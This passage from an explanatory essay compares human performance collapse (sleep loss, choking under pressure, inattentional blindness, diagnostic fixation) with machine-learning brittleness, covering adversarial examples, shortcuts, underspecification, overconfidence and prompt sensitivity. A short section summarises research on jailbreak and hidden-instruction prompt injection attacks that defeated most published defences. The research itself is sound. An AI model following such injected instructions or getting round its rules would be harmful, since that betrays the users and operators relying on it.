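*Extended wakefulness alters the relationship between EEG oscillations and performance* reports that lapses on the vigilance test rose from 3 per cent of trials to 10 per cent when people stayed awake for longer, so about nine responses in ten were still within the time limit. On a newer attention test, lapses rose from 12 to 33 per cent. However, the paper notes that a lower time limit counts more merely slow responses as lapses. Some of the decline therefore comes from people responding more slowly, and the rest from real lapses.

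Many lapses seem to be brief intrusions of sleep. In *Now you hear me, now you don't*, Ong, Asplund and colleagues (2013) found that eyelid closures strongly predicted when sleep-deprived people would stop responding to sounds, but predicted this less well in rested people. Sleep loss also affects more than simple reactions. In *Neurocognitive Consequences of Sleep Deprivation*, Durmer and Dinges list working memory and the control of attention among the abilities it harms most, and a doctor needs both to compare two diagnoses.

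How much a lapse matters depends on the task. A nurse ranking forty patients can lose two seconds without changing anyone's place in the queue, whereas a driver travelling at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres in that time. The risk also grows with the number of signals that need an immediate response. With ten such signals, a lapse rate of 3 per cent gives a 26 per cent chance of missing at least one, and a rate of 10 per cent gives a 65 per cent chance. These figures assume that lapses are independent, but Ong and colleagues found that they become more common the longer a person stays on the task, so they will tend to cluster towards the end.

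Averaging over people also hides differences between them. Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic Interindividual Differences in Neurobehavioral Impairment from Sleep Loss*, presented evidence that vulnerability to sleep loss is a stable trait. *Interindividual differences in attentional vulnerability moderate cognitive performance during sleep restriction* reports on 15 healthy young men who slept less than usual for several nights. Lapses changed markedly among the more vulnerable men but not significantly among the less vulnerable. This contrast is partly an artefact, because the researchers defined vulnerability by how much each man's lapses had increased by the last day of short sleep. Even so, a single curve for the whole group would not describe either the more or the less vulnerable men well.

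### Collapse under pressure

Sports psychologists have long disagreed about whether anxiety lowers performance gradually or suddenly. *Different Approaches to the Study of Stress and Performance in Sport* (Woodman, 2001) reviews the dispute. One influential theory predicted that performance would fall in a straight line as worry increased, but would peak at moderate bodily arousal and decline smoothly on either side. Lew Hardy, a sports psychologist at Bangor, objected that an athlete who has gone "over the top" is unlikely to recover by calming down slightly.

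Hardy and his colleagues proposed the cusp catastrophe model, in which an athlete's performance depends on both cognitive anxiety (worry about the situation and its consequences) and physiological arousal (such as a racing heart). When worry is low, changes in arousal should have small, smooth effects. When worry is high, performance should drop suddenly once arousal passes a certain point, and recover only after arousal has fallen far below that point. This gap between the point of collapse and the point of recovery is called hysteresis.

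The model takes its shape from a branch of mathematics called catastrophe theory. Guastello, Boeh and colleagues (2012), in *Cusp Catastrophe Models for Cognitive Workload and Fatigue*, set out the cubic expression behind it. If x is performance, it settles at a value where

x³ − bx − a = 0.

The asymmetry factor, a, pushes performance towards the good or the bad end. The splitting factor, b, determines whether a change in a affects performance gradually or suddenly. In Hardy's model, a depends on arousal and b depends on worry. Under the sign convention used here, higher values of a mean better performance, so a falls as arousal becomes excessive.

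Rewriting the equation as x³ − bx = a shows where the jump comes from. If b is zero or negative, the left-hand side always rises with x, so it equals a at exactly one point. If b is positive, the left-hand side rises, falls and rises again. It turns at x = −√(b/3), where its value is (2b/3)√(b/3), and at x = √(b/3), where its value is the negative of that. There are three solutions when a lies between those two values, which means a² < 4b³/27, or 4b³ > 27a².

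Of the three solutions, only the highest and the lowest are stable. Performance slightly above the middle solution rises to the highest, and performance slightly below it falls to the lowest. Two equally worried and equally aroused athletes can therefore perform very differently, depending on how each reached that state.

The next table uses invented arousal levels from 0 to 6 and sets *a* to 3 minus the level. Zero on the performance scale is an arbitrary midpoint, so a negative number means poor performance.

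| Arousal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little worry (b = −3), either direction | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0 | −0.32 | −0.60 | −0.82 |
| High worry (b = 3), arousal rising | 2.10 | 2.00 | 1.88 | 1.73 | 1.53 | 1.00 | −2.10 |
| High worry (b = 3), arousal falling | 2.10 | −1.00 | −1.53 | −1.73 | −1.88 | −2.00 | −2.10 |

With little worry, performance declines steadily and recovers along the same path. With high worry, the athlete performs better at first. At level 5 the highest solution meets the middle one, and with any further arousal both disappear. The only solution left is close to −2, so a tiny increase in arousal causes a loss of about 3 units. Calming down to level 4 or even level 2 barely helps, because the low solution still exists there. It disappears only below level 1, and then performance jumps back up. (The table leaves out the improvement that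 Hardy's model predicts when arousal rises from a very low level.)

The best-known support comes from Hardy and Parfitt's experiment with eight female basketball players, published in 1991. The researchers used exercise to raise and lower the players' heart rates before they shot at the basket. In training, performance followed a mild inverted U. Before an important match, when the players were more worried, performance followed a different path depending on whether heart rate was rising or falling.

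Woodman, whose review began as a chapter written with Hardy, is frank about the weaknesses of this research. Few people outside Hardy's circle had tested the model. Several studies found that worry and arousal interact, but generally not exactly as the model predicts. The tests of hysteresis used exercise to raise heart rate, and the body may respond differently to fear. In one study, rock climbers on a steep, slippery face had more adrenaline after the climb but no more noradrenaline, which increases with exercise. In *Anxiety‐induced performance catastrophes*, Hardy, Beattie and Woodman (2007) later investigated whether the effort a task requires, rather than arousal, could explain the earlier evidence of hysteresis.

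An independent test found part of the predicted pattern. In *Effects of increasing and decreasing physiological arousal on anticipation timing performance*, Duncan, Smith and colleagues (2014) had 18 young adults run on a treadmill and press a trigger when a moving light reached a target. Before some trials, the researchers tried to create worry by telling the runners that everyone's scores would be published in ranked order. In these competitive trials, when the light moved quickly, the runners' timing was significantly worse at the highest exercise intensity than at lower ones. In practice trials, intensity made no significant difference.

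But Duncan and colleagues found no hysteresis. Timing in the competitive trials was similar whether intensity was rising or falling. They suggest this may be because the rising and falling trials took place on different days, so less fatigue carried over from one to the other. They also concede that the drop in performance may not have been a catastrophe in the model's sense, possibly because the runners' worry only reached the middle of the scale. Their conclusion that the results "strongly support" the model is hard to accept, because hysteresis is the prediction that best distinguishes the model from an ordinary steep decline.

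Guastello and colleagues tested a related model on mental work. Students played a picture-matching game alone and later against an opponent, sometimes with a reward for winning. A cusp equation, with anxiety as the splitting factor and the reward as the asymmetry factor, explained 53 per cent of the variation in how much their scores changed. A linear equation explained 5 per cent of that variation, and a second linear equation explained 13 per cent of the variation in the second score.

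This comparison favours the cusp equation, because it included each student's starting score and the 5 per cent equation did not. If first and second scores are unrelated and equally spread, the starting score alone explains half the variation in the change between them, even if there is no catastrophe. In the same experiment, a linear equation explained 59 per cent of the variation in fatigue on the main task, compared with 52 per cent for the cusp.

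There is reasonable evidence that worry and high arousal together harm performance more than either does alone, but much weaker evidence that performance drops suddenly and recovers late. Group averages can't show whether individuals collapse suddenly, because if ten athletes each collapse completely at a different level of arousal, their average falls in ten even steps. A convincing test would have to raise and lower the same person's arousal many times while they were worried enough to affect their performance, which is difficult to arrange and hard to justify ethically.

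### Missing what is in plain view

Attention can fail abruptly in people who are neither tired nor frightened. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. In the last case, they inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 did not report seeing it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at the gorilla's location.

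The radiologists who missed the gorilla in a scan showed inattentional blindness, a failure to notice something visible because attention is on something else. They were concentrating on what mattered for their task. People who are short of time also benefit from ignoring most of the information they have, as students did when choosing between gambles against the clock. The drawback for radiologists usually goes unnoticed, because most scans contain nothing as large and unexpected as a gorilla.

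The gorilla result probably overstates how often radiologists would miss something their training covers, because they have no search strategy for gorillas. According to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, they train to detect incidental findings, which are abnormalities other than the one they are searching for, and may have specific search strategies for them. However, the review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five papers on the effect in radiology, and some of them used clinically relevant objects such as a large breast mass. The review also notes that finding one abnormality can make a radiologist less likely to notice another.

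With only 24 participants, the true rate of missing the gorilla could plausibly be anywhere from about 64 to 93 per cent. A more serious limitation here is that each radiologist saw the gorilla in only one case, under one set of conditions, so the experiment provides no degradation curve. It shows that a skilled person can do a familiar task normally and still completely miss a very large object, but not whether the risk increases gradually with fatigue or workload.

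### Holding on to the first diagnosis

A radiologist who misses an object may never have been aware of it, but in fixation a person can know about contrary evidence and still fail to act on it. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, define fixation as a failure to revise an assessment or a course of action despite opportunities to do so. The first assessment usually fits the evidence available at the time. As new evidence arrives, the person overlooks it, discounts it or reinterprets it to fit. A wrong diagnosis counts as fixation only if it persists despite cues that could have led the person to reconsider. Woods and Cook give the operators in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident as an apparent example.

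Some problems encourage fixation because the early cues strongly suggest a wrong answer and the later, usually weaker, cues suggest the right one. Suppose a doctor sees a patient with chest pain and initially thinks indigestion is four times as likely as a heart attack. Each later finding is twice as likely with a heart attack as with indigestion. If the doctor gives the findings their full weight, the odds in favour of indigestion fall from 4 to 2, then 1, then one half, and she changes her mind after the third finding. But if she explains most of each finding away and treats it as only 1.2 times as likely with a heart attack, she needs eight findings to change her mind.

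During those extra five findings, the patient may be getting steadily worse, but the doctor's decision stays completely wrong and then becomes right in one step. Some researchers call fixation "cognitive hysteresis", and it does resemble the cusp model, since in both cases the present state depends on where the person started. A colleague who comes in late and reads all the findings together has no early impression to overcome. Woods and Cook report that breaking a fixation usually takes someone with a fresh point of view.

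Changing one's mind more readily has a drawback too. Not every new signal is important, and a doctor who reconsiders the diagnosis after each one may never form a coherent picture of the patient. Woods and Cook therefore suggest that fixation may be the downside of mental processes that normally work well.

The evidence on fixation comes largely from incidents that investigators reconstructed afterwards. Woods and Cook themselves emphasise that people who know how an event ended overestimate what others could have known at the time. In a study they cite by Caplan, Posner and Cheney, anaesthetists consistently rated identical care as substandard when the patient had a bad outcome and acceptable when the outcome was neutral. An investigator who knows that the patient had a heart attack will likewise find many moments when the doctor "should" have reconsidered. Accident reports are good evidence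 that fixation happens, but not of how often it happens or how quickly the risk rises with stress.

Among these failures, only lapses have a well-measured curve, and much of its smoothness comes from averaging normal responses with moments when the person barely responded. Missing a large object and fixating on a diagnosis are sudden or total failures in the single case, and nobody has shown that they become gradual even on average. Collapse under pressure would also be sudden if the cusp model is right about individuals, which is unproven. A hospital could use the curve for lapses to limit the length of night shifts, but it would still need a second person to notice when a doctor has missed something or stopped reconsidering a diagnosis.

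## Why small changes to an input can overturn a model's decision

A trained model can fail as abruptly as a sleep-deprived person. When researchers altered photographs too slightly for anyone to notice, models that had classified the originals correctly gave confident wrong answers. Unlike MYCIN, a trained model has no hand-written rules to read, so researchers have had to use mathematics and experiments to work out why such a small change matters so much.

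### Many tiny changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the simplest explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear. Other researchers had suspected that the cause was extreme non-linearity, which lets the output bend sharply as the input changes.

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose the inputs are the brightness of 1,000 pixels from a chest scan, each weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and the model classifies the scan as pneumonia if the score is above zero. One patient's scan scores 2, which a standard formula converts into a probability of 88 per cent.

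Someone now changes every pixel by 0.05, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), darkening the pixels with positive weights and brightening those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so all 1,000 changes together lower it by 5, from 2 to −3. The probability of pneumonia falls to 5 per cent, which reverses the model's answer.

If the person instead brightens or darkens each pixel at random, each change still moves the score by 0.005, but about half raise it and half lower it, so most cancel out. The typical net shift grows with the square root of the number of changes, so it is √1,000 × 0.005, or about 0.16. The probability of pneumonia stays between roughly 86 and 90 per cent. Reversing the answer would take a shift of 2, more than twelve times the typical size, which random changes almost never produce.

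| Number of inputs | Shift when every sign is chosen | Typical shift when signs are random | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.16 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 500 | 1.6 | 316 |

The table keeps every weight at 0.1, which exaggerates the growth, because a model with more inputs usually has smaller weights. But the ratio in the last column doesn't depend on the size of the weights. The same model can therefore have an almost flat degradation curve for random noise and a very steep one for deliberately chosen changes.

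Goodfellow and colleagues chose the signs for a deep network by calculating how its error would respond to a slight change in each pixel. They then moved every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that would increase the error. They first tried this on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent when each pixel changed by 0.25. People can see a change of that size but can still read the digits. A deeper network that classified all ten digits got 89.4 per cent of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. For a large network that classified photographs, a change of 0.007 per pixel changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

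They also tested whether training on random noise would protect a network against these attacks. Networks trained on noisy digits still misclassified 86 to 90 per cent of the adversarial examples. This fits the arithmetic, since random noise almost never comes close to the harmful combination of signs. When they trained a larger network on adversarial examples, its error rate fell to 17.9 per cent, but its average confidence in the remaining errors was still 81.4 per cent.

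The argument is exact for a linear model but only approximate for a deep network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the approximation by tracing how a network's output changes between an image and its adversarial version. If the linear explanation were right, the output should follow a straight line between the two. Instead, it changed slope, and did so more often in the adversarial direction than in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption, which seems right for the strict version of the explanation. But a score can change slope many times and still fall most of the way, so small effects could add up in a deep network too, if less simply than in the example.

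### Patterns that are real but fragile

Adding up small effects doesn't explain why a model's weights respond to such faint patterns. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that classifiers were not learning the true concepts behind the labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that the faint patterns are real evidence of the correct label, and that training a model only for accuracy encourages it to use them.

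"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With the label y written as 1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an attacker changes every input, within a fixed limit, to make y × f(x) as low as possible. Suppose this average is 0.6 for the shape of an animal's ears, and an attacker can lower it by 0.1. For a faint texture in the fur, the average is 0.8, but an attacker can lower it by 1. Ordinary training favours the texture because its average is higher. Under attack, the average falls to 0.5 for the ears and −0.2 for the texture, so the texture now tends to point to the wrong answer.

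To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a set of training pictures that looks mislabelled to a person. They started with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they picked a class at random, altered the picture slightly until an ordinary model assigned it to that class, and labelled it as that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", for example. A new model trained only on these pictures correctly classified 63.3 per cent of unaltered test photographs, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for a model trained normally.

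In a harder version, the new label followed a fixed rule, so every dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". A model that learned from the visible animals would then label every dog in the test a cat. The new model still got 43.7 per cent right, which it could only do by learning the faint patterns that the alterations had added. This is strong evidence that at least some adversarial changes carry information about the classes. It also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one model often fools another, since two models trained on similar data are likely to learn the same patterns.

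Other researchers have narrowed the claim. Ilyas and colleagues noted that Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples that don't use fragile features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile features are. It argues that if they were as useful as natural ones, a model should be able to learn good general descriptions of images from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile features are small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

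Fragile features are a concrete reason for the trade-off between peak performance and ductility that Bush and colleagues assumed. A model that ignores the fur texture is harder to fool but loses accurate evidence. The trade-off isn't universal, since Ilyas and colleagues also describe a case in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training produces an accurate, fragile one.

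### Cues that work only in the training data

A fragile feature still helps a model classify ordinary new pictures, but other cues stop helping as soon as the model is used outside the setting where its developers collected the data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data drawn from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data.

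They illustrate this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would have solved the task: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and position. The network learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing once stars and moons could appear anywhere. The training data contained nothing to show that the developers wanted it to use shape.

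Photographs contain similar coincidences. Cows usually stand on grass, so a model can learn to detect grass and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Many image models also rely on texture more than shape, and classify a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant as an elephant. Larger datasets don't necessarily remove the problem, because most of a million cow photographs will still show grass.

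People and animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls, despite their poor colour vision, but were smelling the paint. The researchers also compare shortcuts to a student memorising a chapter and doing well in a multiple-choice exam without understanding it. When recognising objects, however, people depend less on the surroundings than models do. They respond faster when an object appears where they expect it, but their accuracy falls much less than a model's when the usual context is missing.

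Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, attributes this difference to expectations. A driver who sees a lane marking half covered by snow infers where the rest of it is, but a vision model has to match the visible edges to patterns it has learned. She concludes that machine learning fundamentally lacks this kind of reasoning. Her examples came mostly from the vision systems of the time, so they support a narrower conclusion about those systems.

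### Chest X-rays and the hospitals they came from

The best-known example of a shortcut in medicine comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai scans, 1.2 per cent of the NIH scans and 1.0 per cent of the Indiana scans.

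The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia above a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on scans from NIH and Mount Sinai reached 0.931 on new scans from the same two places, but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

Much of the higher score could have come from telling the hospitals apart. About 91 per cent of the pneumonia scans in the pooled data came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 per cent of the scans without pneumonia came from NIH. If someone picks one scan of each kind at random, the chance that the pneumonia scan is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH is 0.91 × 0.80, or about 0.73. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, using no information about the lungs, gets all those pairs right.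 In another quarter of pairs, both scans come from the same hospital, and the rule gets half of them right by chance. The total is about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

A network can easily learn which hospital a scan came from. One trained to do this was right for over 99.9 per cent of NIH and Mount Sinai scans. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but removing it would not have hidden the source, because most regions of a typical NIH scan were enough on their own to identify where it came from. A network also separated Mount Sinai's emergency scans from its inpatient scans without error, partly because the two departments used machines from different manufacturers.

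The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 is less alarming than it first looks, because the pooled model ranked patients in Indiana about as well as it ranked patients within either of its training hospitals. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai scans alone and 0.733 on NIH scans alone. In Indiana it mainly lost the advantage it had gained from identifying a scan's hospital, so the original 0.931 had overstated how well it could detect pneumonia.

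A further experiment by Zech and colleagues gives better evidence that the shortcut does harm. They drew training sets in which 5 per cent of all patients had pneumonia, but varied how the cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
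| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better clue, the models did better at familiar hospitals and seemed to do worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 scans there showed pneumonia, and the ranges of plausible values overlap. The gap between the second and third columns is much clearer. A developer who had tested only at the original two hospitals would have chosen the model that scored worst in Indiana.

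Testing at another hospital doesn't catch every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and many scans that show a collapsed lung also show the tube. A model that detects tubes could do well in every hospital and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

### Models with equal scores that behave differently

In the hospital and chest-tube examples, training favors the shortcut because it improves the model's score on the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a problem that can arise even when the data don't favor the wrong rule. Training is underspecified if it can produce many different models that score equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. Which model a developer gets may then depend on arbitrary choices, such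 as the random numbers that set the network's initial weights.

Suppose two readings, P and Q, are always equal in a hospital's records, and a patient needs urgent care if P + Q is above 3. One model learns to score patients by 2P, another by 2Q and a third by P + Q. No test on those records can distinguish them. In a new ward, a patient has P = 3 and Q = 0.5. The models give scores of 6, 1 and 3.5, so the second fails to flag a patient who needs urgent care.

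D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in real networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with the same data and settings but each with a different random seed (the number that determines the random choices made in training). They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model already trained on far more images. They tested the copies on ordinary photographs, on distorted versions of them, and on photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

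| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Unusual positions and settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on distorted ones. Copies with equal scores can also disagree about individual photographs. Two copies gave different answers for 16 per cent of ordinary photographs and for 51 per cent of photographs showing objects in unusual positions and settings.

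Underspecification explains the differences between these copies, but not why all of them did so badly. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by an average of 56 points, and the standard deviation between copies was 2.4 points, so choosing the best of the 50 copies would recover only a small part of the loss. The pixelation was also at the benchmark's highest severity, so this is not a small change to the input.

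The effect may matter more in medicine, where a hospital usually installs one copy. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in diabetic patients, then tested them on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The copies differed more on the new camera than on the standard test. Two copies had equally well-calibrated confidence on every familiar camera but quite different calibration on the new one. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain the extra variation (p = 0.007).

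### High confidence far from the data

These failures would do less harm if a model's confidence fell on unfamiliar inputs. But Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that confidence rises in ReLU networks, a very common kind, when an input moves far enough from the training data.

Their proof concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The switching points divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and the network follows a different linear function in each.

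Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it outwards in a straight line. The regions have no dents or holes, so the input can't re-enter one it has left. Because there are only finitely many regions, it must stay in one of them beyond some distance. Within that region, the score for each class changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, one class's lead keeps growing, and the network's confidence in it approaches 100 per cent.

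If there are two classes and the leading one is ahead by 0.5 × α, the usual formula gives a confidence of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.5α)).

| α | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in score | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Confidence | 62% | 73% | 88% | 99.3% | 99.995% |

Making an input larger doesn't make it better evidence for the class. If a clerk enters a patient's weight in grams where a network expects kilograms, the value is 1,000 times too large, so a small mistake can move the record far from the training data. Unless other software rejects the entry, the network may return an extremely confident answer. Rescaling the network's confidence afterwards doesn't help, because the top class's lead over the others still grows without limit as the input grows.

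The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum, so Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on real images and noise. A network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs had an average confidence of 95 per cent on new photographs of the same kind, 80 per cent on pictures of house numbers, and 82.5 per cent on noise. A network trained on handwritten digits was less confident on noise, at 46 per cent. But when the researchers adjusted the noise slightly to raise confidence, both networks reached 100 per cent.

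Training the CIFAR-10 network to give low confidence on noise and images close to it reduced its confidence on noise to 10 per cent, the right level for ten classes, without reducing its accuracy on ordinary photographs. Confidence fell to 26 per cent on house numbers but stayed at 76 per cent on photographs of other kinds of objects. So training can correct much of the overconfidence on inputs that look nothing like the training images, but much less on inputs that look similar to them and belong to none of the known classes.

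### Rewording a question to a language model

The proof doesn't cover today's large language models, because they compare the words in a text with one another in a way that isn't linear in any region. But their answers, too, sometimes change when a user phrases or lays out the same question differently.

The most dramatic results are no longer recent. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023, scored 9.38 per cent with its worst prompt and 45.48 points higher with its best. It also reviews a study in which Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed which models performed best. *Promptception* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that formatting alone could change performance by up to 40 per cent.

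A model can give most people steady answers even if its worst prompt does very badly, so the gap between the best and worst prompts doesn't measure what happens to a typical user. Trying many wordings and keeping the most harmful one is similar to what the attacker does in choosing the sign of every pixel change, while an ordinary user's wording is closer to random noise.

Part of the reported sensitivity also came from the way researchers marked the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models, including members of the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They found that much of the variation came from rigid scoring methods, which often marked a correct answer wrong because its wording differed from the answer key. For example, suppose a model gets 85 of 100 questions right with either of two prompts, but with the second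 prompt, 20 of its correct answers say "myocardial infarction" where the answer key says "heart attack". A program that looks for an exact match will score the model at 85 per cent with the first prompt and 65 per cent with the second. Hua and colleagues concluded that modern models are less sensitive to changes in the prompt than researchers had believed.

Models remain somewhat sensitive to small changes in wording, and the effect varies a good deal between models and tasks. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models with slightly reworded questions over several turns of a conversation. Accuracy fell by an average of 15.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku on mathematical problems, but by only about 3 per cent for GPT-4o on a test of general knowledge. GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 1.5 Flash showed slight declines. The tasks differed, so the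 models are hard to compare. Simple follow-up prompts had a similar effect, so some of the decline may come from asking again rather than from the new wording.

Larger models seem to cope better on average with small changes to prompts, and giving a model a few worked examples can also help, according to earlier research described in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026). But the paper also cites a test of open models in which even strong performers did much worse on their worst prompts, and researchers often could not predict which prompts those would be. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), which analysed 132,000 prompt variations, reports a regular relation between a prompt's average performance and the stability of its results.

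These results suggest that newer models are steadier than those of 2023, but the improvement is smaller than the gap between the headline figures, because better scoring accounts for some of that gap. It is also unclear how far the results apply to the most recent models, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku both date from 2024 and their developers have since replaced them.

Researchers know less about why rewording a prompt can change a model's decision than about why changing pixels can. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) treats a language model as a mathematical function and uses a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a given point, starting with a straight line. A model converts words into long lists of numbers, so a new wording changes many of them. The straight-line part adds up the effects of these changes, much as Goodfellow and colleagues did with pixels.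 The approximation is only accurate for small changes, and replacing even one word may change the numbers a lot.

### Deliberate attacks on current models

Deliberate attacks remain a much harder test than rewording. In an early demonstration cited by Cummings, four black and white stickers on a stop sign led a vision model to classify it as a speed limit sign. Training on adversarial examples is still a leading defence for image models. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Robustness Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) used it to reach about 74 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a standard set of attacks, when the best models scored close to 100 per cent on unaltered photographs. They estimated that people would get only about 90 per cent of the attacked images right, because some alterations change what the picture shows. By that estimate, the model trailed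 people by about 16 percentage points, though it was about 26 points short of a perfect score.

Some attackers write prompts to make a language model break its rules, and others hide instructions in a document that the model will process. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against these attacks. They adapted their attacks to each defence and broke most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, though the original tests of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. A defence that stops a fixed list of known attacks may therefore offer little protection against someone who can keep trying.

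### A rule that tolerates the wrong weights

Formulas are not inherently brittle. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) showed that some very simple ones keep working even when most of their weights are wrong. He called them "improper" because nobody had calculated the best weights from data. Instead, a person chooses a handful of relevant measures, decides whether each should count for or against, puts them on the same scale and adds them up.

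In one of his examples, judges used ten measures to predict the grades of 90 graduate students in psychology. The judges' predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Formulas with random weights of the correct sign averaged 0.51. Equal weights reached 0.60, and statistically fitted weights reached 0.57 on new cases. Fitted weights did better in another example, distinguishing neurosis from psychosis, where they reached 0.46 and equal weights only 0.34.

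When people who score well on one measure tend to score well on the others, moving weight between the measures changes the ranking very little. Suppose the correct weights for four measures are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and each pair of measures has a correlation of 0.3. A formula with four equal weights gives the most important measure half the weight it should have, but its scores still have a correlation of 0.94 with those of the correct formula. If the equal-weight formula also counts that measure in the wrong direction, the correlation drops to 0.41.

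Signs matter here for the same reason they matter to someone attacking an image model. Errors in the size of the weights partly cancel out, whereas an attacker chooses every change to push the score the same way. Dawes's formulas also have too few inputs for tiny changes to add up to much. With ten inputs and weights of 0.1, changing every input by 0.05 in the worst direction shifts the score by only 0.05.

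Equal weights are a poor choice when options that score well on one measure tend to score badly on another. In the earlier ambulance example, North is closer but South has better specialist care. Equal weights give North an average of 7.0 and South 6.5, so the patient would go to the wrong hospital.

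## Why a small internal fault can disable a whole network

Dawes's formulas keep working when most of their weights are wrong. In the 1980s, some psychologists and computer scientists similarly argued that a neural network, like a brain, can survive damage because it spreads its knowledge over many connections. Modern networks do tolerate a good deal of random damage, but researchers have found language models with billions of weights that stop producing sensible text when a single weight is set to zero.

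### Knowledge spread over many connections

The simplest way to store knowledge in a network is to give each item its own unit, a small processor that adds up the signals it receives and passes on a result. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls this a local representation. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many items. *Imperfect patterns* (Coyne, 2023) quotes the three researchers' claim that a network's retrieval of stored patterns "degrades gracefully both under degraded input and under damage".

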